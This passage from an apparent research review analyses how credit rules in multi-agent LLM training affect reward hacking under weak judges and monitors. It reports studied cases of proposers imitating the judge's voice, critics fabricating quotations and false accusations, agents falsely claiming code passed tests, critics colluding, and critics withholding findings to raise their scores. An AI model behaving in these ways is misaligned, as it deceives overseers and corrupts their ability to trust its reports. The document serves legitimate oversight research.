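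Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both roles on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The "RLAIF" in the title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. "Reward hacking" means raising that reward without doing the task better. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

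| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Probably more important, it kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The proposer learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and was doing so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. A developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

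The critic's behavior also got worse during training. It often conceded early on but rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer answer the critic helped this weak judge, although both sides resorted to bold type and capital letters.

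These results also depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate while its critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate a dishonest critic. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer. The critic is there to make the proposer's training harder, so its lies do no harm if the proposer still learns to answer correctly. That reasoning doesn't apply to an oversight chain in which a person will read the objections and act on them, because debate training may produce a good programmer but a bad reviewer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn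 that two models could collude to fool the judge, and hope to prevent this by starting from models that don't yet collude.

A developer could reward the critic for making the judge right. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen proposer, using correct answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge to accept right solutions and reject wrong ones. The critic learned only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so it could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too noisy. Any reward based on the judge's belief has this weakness, even when the correct answer is available.

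### When does a critic help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines the judge's role without training any model. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model acted as a critic that was free to agree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

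The researchers measured the judge's performance as an average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this average by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, though one of those gains halved to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings it made no detectable difference. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is useful for training because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the proposer to produce more of them.

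The critic helped only when it classified solutions better than the judge did alone. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough. The judge also had to test the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from debates with a critic. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge had begun herding, summarising the critic's opinion instead of examining it.

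Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before it relies on a critic's objections. If the critic classifies no better than the judge, rewarding it for changing the judge's mind mostly rewards persuasion.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. For labelling answers, a developer might therefore give each critic one turn, which would also remove any reason to save an objection for later. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this to training, where a rebuttal could teach the models something even if it rarely changes a verdict. In the DeepMind experiment, though, the weak judge did benefit from a rebuttal.

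### Verdicts that change the outcome

Critics sometimes help decide the outcome that determines their reward. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders who each have private information, take turns trading under a market scoring rule, and then vote. The average of their votes settles the market. If the second trader is likely enough to take part, the two collude without talking to each other.

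Suppose A and B are the critics in this market, which starts at a judgment of 0.5, pays by the logarithmic rule, and scores them against a vote on whether the patch is faulty. In one equilibrium, A moves the judgment to 0.8, B moves it to 1, and both vote "faulty". A earns 0.470 and B earns 0.223, together the most the rule can pay. B's vote depends only on A's move, not on anything B has found. If B usually skips the market and votes honestly, A earns more by predicting B's vote, and the judgment becomes informative again. The simplest protection is to keep critics out of any vote used to score them.

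Even without a vote, a prediction can change the event it predicts, which researchers call *performative prediction*. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A prediction of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a prediction of 20% leaves the risk at 90% because the patient gets no extra care. The most accurate prediction is exactly 70%, which also leaves the patient without extra care.

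The hospital could ask for two predictions instead, one for each course of action. But only the prediction for the chosen action can be checked, so a forecaster can lie about the other to influence the choice. Suppose a developer wants the patch that is most likely to work. Patch X works with probability 0.5 and patch Y with probability 0.25. If a critic reports both probabilities honestly, the developer chooses X and the critic's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the critic claims that X works with probability only 0.2 and still reports Y honestly, the developer chooses Y, and the critic's expected score rises to −0.562 because Y's outcome is easier to predict.

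Delta scoring doesn't solve this. If the starting judgment for both patches is 0.5, a critic earns nothing for being honest about X, because there is nothing to correct, but earns 0.131 for steering the developer towards Y.

Hudson's remedy is to have at least two critics predict both results and to pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two critics, A earns

S(p_A, e) − S(p_B, e),

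where p_A and p_B are their predictions for the patch that the developer chooses. An easier outcome raises both scores equally, so A gains nothing by steering the choice. For each patch, the developer believes the more favourable prediction, and then picks the patch that looks best. If A claims that X has a 0.2 chance of working and B honestly says 0.5, the developer still chooses X, and A loses 0.223 to B on average. If both critics run X down, either of them can gain 0.223 by telling the truth.

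Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the developer chooses the best action and gets an honest prediction for it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, so a developer who wants this kind of honesty has to choose one deliberately. Predictions for the rejected action may still be somewhat wrong, since nothing tests them.

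In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained on their own score alone learned to steer the decision-maker. They became less accurate overall about the available actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under the zero-sum rule, both the models' accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The rule also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. One version of it, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, reduced steering faster than training that only removed the reward for steering.

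The proofs assume that all critics have the same information. Critics in an oversight chain usually don't, and the zero-sum rule then discourages them from sharing what they know. Suppose A has a finding that is right 80% of the time and B knows nothing about the patch. If both submit sealed predictions, A expects to earn 0.193 and B expects to lose the same amount. If A speaks first and B repeats its prediction, both earn nothing. A therefore does better to withhold its finding until B has submitted a prediction.

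## What happens in experiments that change only the credit rule?

The predictions so far about what each rule teaches assume that training finds the behavior with the highest reward. To test them directly, researchers would train the same models on the same task with the same algorithm and change only how each agent is rewarded. Such experiments are rare, and the clearest two use agents that share a task but don't form a strict chain.

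### Hunting for contradictions

The first experiment is the credit study by He and colleagues, whose runs with Qwen3.5-4B illustrated the reporting thresholds. Each set of software documentation contained 160 passages and 20 planted contradictions. A model created each contradiction by rewriting one passage of a pair, and four judges had to accept the conflict as real and natural. Agents worked in parallel and could open any passage and post messages on a shared board. The group's answer combined all the pairs its members claimed were contradictory.

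Training ran for 40 steps of eight questions each, in groups of four. Under "own success", each agent's reward was the F1 score of its own list. Under team reward, it was the F1 of the combined list. Under Shapley credit, it depended mainly on the agent's Shapley share of that combined F1. The study also included two other baselines, one that imitated successful runs and one with a single trainee. These are the results on unseen documents, in percent:

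| Training | Recall, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Recall, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.1 |
| Imitating successful runs | 7.8 | 30.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
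| One trainee | 5.2 | 25.6 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 16.3 |

With 20 contradictions to find, an untrained group of four models reported roughly 1.2 real ones and 2.5 false ones per run. Training that rewarded each model for its own success led to 1.1 real and 7.9 false, team reward led to 1.7 real and 9.2 false, and Shapley credit led to 1.8 real and 1.3 false. Shapley credit therefore helped mostly by reducing false claims.

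In groups of eight, the F1 benefit nearly vanished (20.1 with training and 19.5 without), although precision was still much higher. The 0.6-point difference could easily be noise. In a related test, where each agent could open only some of the passages, He and colleagues give 95% intervals that extend about two to four points either side of the F1 gains.

Training under the own success rule more than doubled an agent's F1 when the researchers tested it alone, but groups of these agents did worse than untrained groups. This is probably because the agents tended to find the same real contradictions, which count only once in the combined list, while their false claims differed and added up.

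Team reward also did poorly on precision, but it slightly raised F1, which was the reward. At an F1 of 10.5%, an extra claim raises the score whenever it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. The extra claims that agents made under team reward were right about 6% of the time. Training encouraged these claims because the reward penalized false ones very little.

Shapley credit has almost the same threshold, so it didn't succeed by requiring more caution. Its threshold is slightly lower for a claim that no other agent makes, because smaller groups have lower F1 scores. It more likely succeeded because a team reward is noisier. Under Shapley credit, a false claim mostly lowers the reward of the agent that made it, so training is more likely to discourage the behaviour that produced the claim. The improvement apparently took time, since precision had fallen slightly by steps 6–10.

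### Who earns what for a shared finding?

He and colleagues illustrate the three rules with a simpler score and one run that has four real contradictions. Each real contradiction on the agents' combined list adds 0.25, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. Agent 1 reports two real contradictions, X and Y. Agent 2 reports X and a false claim, and agent 3 reports three false claims. The combined list has two real contradictions and four false claims, so the group scores 0.25.

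The last column adds delta scoring, for a chain in which the agents report in this order.

| Agent | Own success | Team reward | Shapley share | Delta scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: X and Y | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 2: X and one false claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
| 3: three false claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The own-success rule gives full credit for X twice. Team reward gives agent 3, which only did harm, as much as agent 1. Shapley shares split the credit for X between agents 1 and 2 and penalize each agent for its own false claims. Delta scoring credits only agent 1 for X, which leaves agent 2 with a negative total reward.

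Splitting the credit for a duplicate only weakens the incentive to copy, as in the patch example, although He and colleagues say it removes the incentive. A fourth agent that repeated X and Y from the shared board without opening any passages would earn 0.208, the same as agent 1, which found both.

The rule in the experiment added team reward and citation credit to Shapley shares. Team reward made up a quarter of each agent's credit. Half of any positive share also went to the agents whose messages the claim had cited, which can reward an agent for a clue that only helps another agent. In the test with restricted passages, F1 rose by 3.0 points after 20 steps with citation credit and by 2.5 without it. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the shares, and it is still unclear whether citation credit helps.

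Dividing credit carefully does not make up for a bad score either. He and colleagues also trained with Shapley credit and citation payments on a looser score, snippet coverage, which does not penalize false claims. Claims per run rose from 2.1 to 17.7, and precision on unseen documents fell from 33% to 12%. That is about as bad as the result from rewarding each model for its own success, even though the same Shapley and citation rule reached 58.4% with F1 as the score.

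### A monitor that never sees the tests

The score in the contradiction hunt was based on the truth. Andrew Park's 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, studied a reward that is easier to fool. Three agents discuss a programming problem in a group chat of up to eight turns and then submit code. Each is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, now an old model, with its own small set of trainable weights. Their instructions describe the chat as private, but a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, reads the whole chat and the code and gives a score between 0 and 1.

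That score is the team's only reward. The monitor stays frozen and never sees the tests, which Park ran separately to find out whether the code worked. He compared three credit rules:

- Every agent receives the monitor's score for the team.
- The monitor grades each agent's contribution, and each agent receives its own grade.
- Each agent receives the team's score minus the score the monitor would give if that agent had written its contribution again and the others' had stayed the same.

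Park calls the third rule COMA, although it uses fresh scores from the monitor instead of COMA's trained predictor. He trained five versions under each rule for 240 steps and tested them on 50 new problems.

| Credit rule | Share of code that passed | Monitor's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Per-agent grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
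| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Under counterfactual credit, the monitor's average score exceeded the pass rate by 0.10 at step 120 and by 0.03 at step 240. The difference in this excess between shared reward and counterfactual credit is about two and a half standard errors, but the difference in pass rates is only one and a half. The evidence that counterfactual credit reduced the excess is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produced better code than shared reward.

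The monitor's score exceeded the truth by the same average amount under per-agent grades as under shared reward. The grades mainly made that excess more consistent from one training run to the next, although Park concludes that they widen the gap.

An average score close to the pass rate also doesn't mean that the monitor judged individual programs well. If it had given every program 0.63 when the pass rate was 0.60, its average would still have been only 0.03 too high. Across all four settings, it gave failing programs 0.61 on average and passing programs 0.73. About four in five failing programs got at least 0.5. One that got 0.8 was supposed to count how often a piece of text occurs but missed overlapping occurrences. Another failing program also got 0.8, and the monitor wrote that the team "demonstrated a clear understanding of the mathematical concepts".

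### Why did counterfactual credit resist gaming?

Park attributes this to counterfactual credit tying an agent's reward to its real effect, but that effect is on the monitor's score, not on the tests. Suppose the monitor adds 0.2 whenever the chat contains a polite round of peer review. If two agents have already supplied one, counterfactual credit gives a third agent nothing for joining in, because the bonus would be added anyway. Shared reward gives all three agents the extra 0.2.

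Counterfactual credit gives no protection against a trick that works for one agent alone. Suppose an agent can win the 0.2 by itself, by falsely stating that the code passed every test. If it does this half the time, a rewritten contribution would win 0.1 on average, so the agent's credit is 0.1 when it lies and −0.1 when it doesn't. The difference is 0.2, the same as under shared reward. If it lies 90% of the time, its credit is 0.02 when it lies and −0.18 when it doesn't, and the difference is still 0.2. Once it always lies, its credit is zero, but leaving out the lie would still lower that credit by 0.2.

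As with leave-one-out credit, the incentive is the same as under a team reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. In the peer-review example, when the other two agents have already secured the bonus, shared reward gives the third the same 0.2 whether it joins in or not, so on average it doesn't favour joining in either. In theory, both rules push agents to please the monitor, and agents might learn to do so faster under the less noisy one.

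Park's teams may have behaved so differently because the theorem doesn't cover his version. The program rewrote one agent's contribution but kept the others' replies to the original, so the baseline still depended partly on what that agent had first written.

Park describes training as multiplying each agent's credit by an advantage that the whole team shared. This advantage measured how far the monitor's score for that run was above or below the average for the same problem. Taken literally, this means that if an agent's contribution hurt a run that scored below average, training reinforces the harmful contribution, because a negative credit times a negative advantage is positive. A contribution that barely affected the monitor's score has almost no influence on training.

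The counterfactual teams may therefore have learned less from the monitor, both good and bad. However, their pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 rise under shared reward. Park tested the teams on new problems at steps 120 and 240 but not before training, so it isn't clear whether counterfactual credit improved the code or shared reward made it worse. A better test would give the monitor a known weakness that a single agent can exploit. Park suggests a similar test, planting an adversarial agent in the team.

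### Did the agents free-ride or hold back?

Park also looked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the original model and measuring how much the monitor's score changed. In the three-agent teams, the score changed by at most 0.03, though the text and the results table disagree about the direction of some changes. Park infers that no agent was doing the others' work and that there was little free-riding. But replacing a free-rider would also change the score very little, so this result can't rule out free-riding. The monitor also barely distinguished good code from bad, so changes in its score are a poor guide to which agents did useful work.

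To check whether agents held back in teams, he compared what they contributed alone with what they contributed in a team. The gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 for the teams, and no credit rule stood out. The same test gave 0.33 for the single agent, which had no team to hold back from. The test showed no clear sign of holding back, but it may not have been very sensitive.

In a third probe, a simple program used only the words in the chat to predict whether a run was in the half with the larger overpayments. It was right 67% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy for the counterfactual teams was 73%, so the agents' wording still helped to predict overpayment under the rule that reduced it most.

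This is one student project with one pair of models, one kind of task and 50 test problems. It shows that a credit rule can matter a lot when the judge is weak, but the size of the effect could be quite different with other models or tasks. Counterfactual credit also needed three extra scores from the monitor for every run, one per agent.

### Agents that act in a fixed order

A more chain-like comparison comes from Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, who trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer to write programs in that order. Each was a Qwen3-1.7B model with its own trainable weights, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. One set of runs gave every agent this reward. The other gave agent k

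E[R | turns 1 to k] − E[R | turns 1 to k − 1],

where R is the final reward. This is the version of the delta payment based on the expected final score. To estimate it without running more tests, the researchers grouped similar outputs together and fitted a statistical model to the rewards of runs they already had.

Averaged over training, the reward was 0.948 with individual credit and 0.867 with shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. Individual credit did better on four tasks, worse on four and the same on two. Both rules reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the main benefit was faster learning, and the evidence for that was borderline (p = 0.051). The runs with individual credit also used four times their default learning rate to make up for smaller rewards, so the comparison changed more than the credit rule.

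A simulation in the same paper shows that when contributions are complements, individual credit based on a poor model of how they combine can be worse than no individual credit. Two agents choose numbers in turn and get a reward of 1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and −1 otherwise. As with the two halves of the timeout problem, neither choice has any value alone. Deshmukh and colleagues measured how much reward the agents missed while learning. They missed 0.104 under shared reward, 0.144 when the statistical model gave each agent a separate contribution and added the contributions up, and 0.084 when the model included pairs of choices.

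Chen and colleagues used C3, the method from *The Trace Is the State*, to train a pair of agents in which one writes a plan and the other solves a mathematics problem. The pair reached 82.8% accuracy on a standard set of problems when C3 credited individual messages, against 74.5% when both agents received one score for the whole run. This result is much firmer than the COSAC result because each method had five training runs. On two easier sets, the methods scored the same or nearly the same.

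This comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the credit rule either. Both methods used eight attempts per problem, but C3 drew two plans with four solutions each, while the shared-reward method drew eight separate plans with one solution each. Some of the gain could come from training on several solutions to the same plan.

The second agent always built on the first, so the experiment also provides little evidence about redundant critics. In longer chains, the credit became less reliable. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 when they added a verifier, and 0.01 for a chain of ten. With so many agents still to act, the choice of opening message had little effect on the final result that could be measured.

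Longer chains should also benefit most from individual credit. In Deshmukh and colleagues' simulations, shared reward was slightly better than individual credit with two agents but clearly worse with ten. Similarly, Ben-Gal and Tong found that individual credit sped up learning with nine parallel agents, but they detected no difference with three.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding a thinker and a solver, using the same training algorithm for each. The first gave both agents a shared reward. The second gave the thinker leave-one-out credit. The third based the reward on whether the final answer was correct, and the agents' grades of themselves and each other could adjust it only slightly. Across 15 combinations of models and tests, leave-one-out credit beat shared reward seven times, lost five times and tied three times. Grading beat shared reward six times, lost three times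 and tied six times.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so these results don't establish which credit rule is best. They suggest that grades from fellow agents are fairly harmless when most of the reward comes from a correct answer, unlike in Park's experiment, where the grades were the entire reward.

### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment seems to train several critics in a fixed order and compare delta scoring with the other rules. *Critique-RL* comes closest, but it trained a single critic, and the delta version of its revision reward had much the same effect as the plain version. Testing the incentive to wait requires at least two critics, at least one of which gets another turn.

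Work on individual messages is scarce in general. Of the 84 works in Zhang's May 2026 survey, only C3 explicitly estimates a message's value by comparing the message with alternatives. Oversight research has more often varied the procedure than the reward. For example, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found no significant difference between debates in which the two sides took turns and debates in which they spoke at the same time, but they didn't train any models.

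Herding is largely untested too. Deshmukh and colleagues trained four agents that answered science questions in order and could read all earlier answers, an ideal setting for herding. They measured how often the team earned its reward, but not how often a later agent abandoned a correct answer. They did notice something similar in untrained groups of 16 agents. Agents with a shared board converged on whatever was posted first, and together reported fewer distinct contradictions than agents that couldn't communicate. They don't report whether Shapley credit reduced this.

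All the contradiction hunters also shared one set of weights, so training on one agent's false claim made every agent more cautious. If critics had separate weights, one could learn to check while another learned to copy. Park's agents had separate trainable weights, but he tested them only with the probes described above.

The trained models in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, and the contradiction study used only 320 training questions. A small model in a short run may never try holding back an objection, and training can't reinforce a strategy that is never tried. A more capable critic could infer from a description of the rule that holding back would increase its reward, and try it on the first patch.
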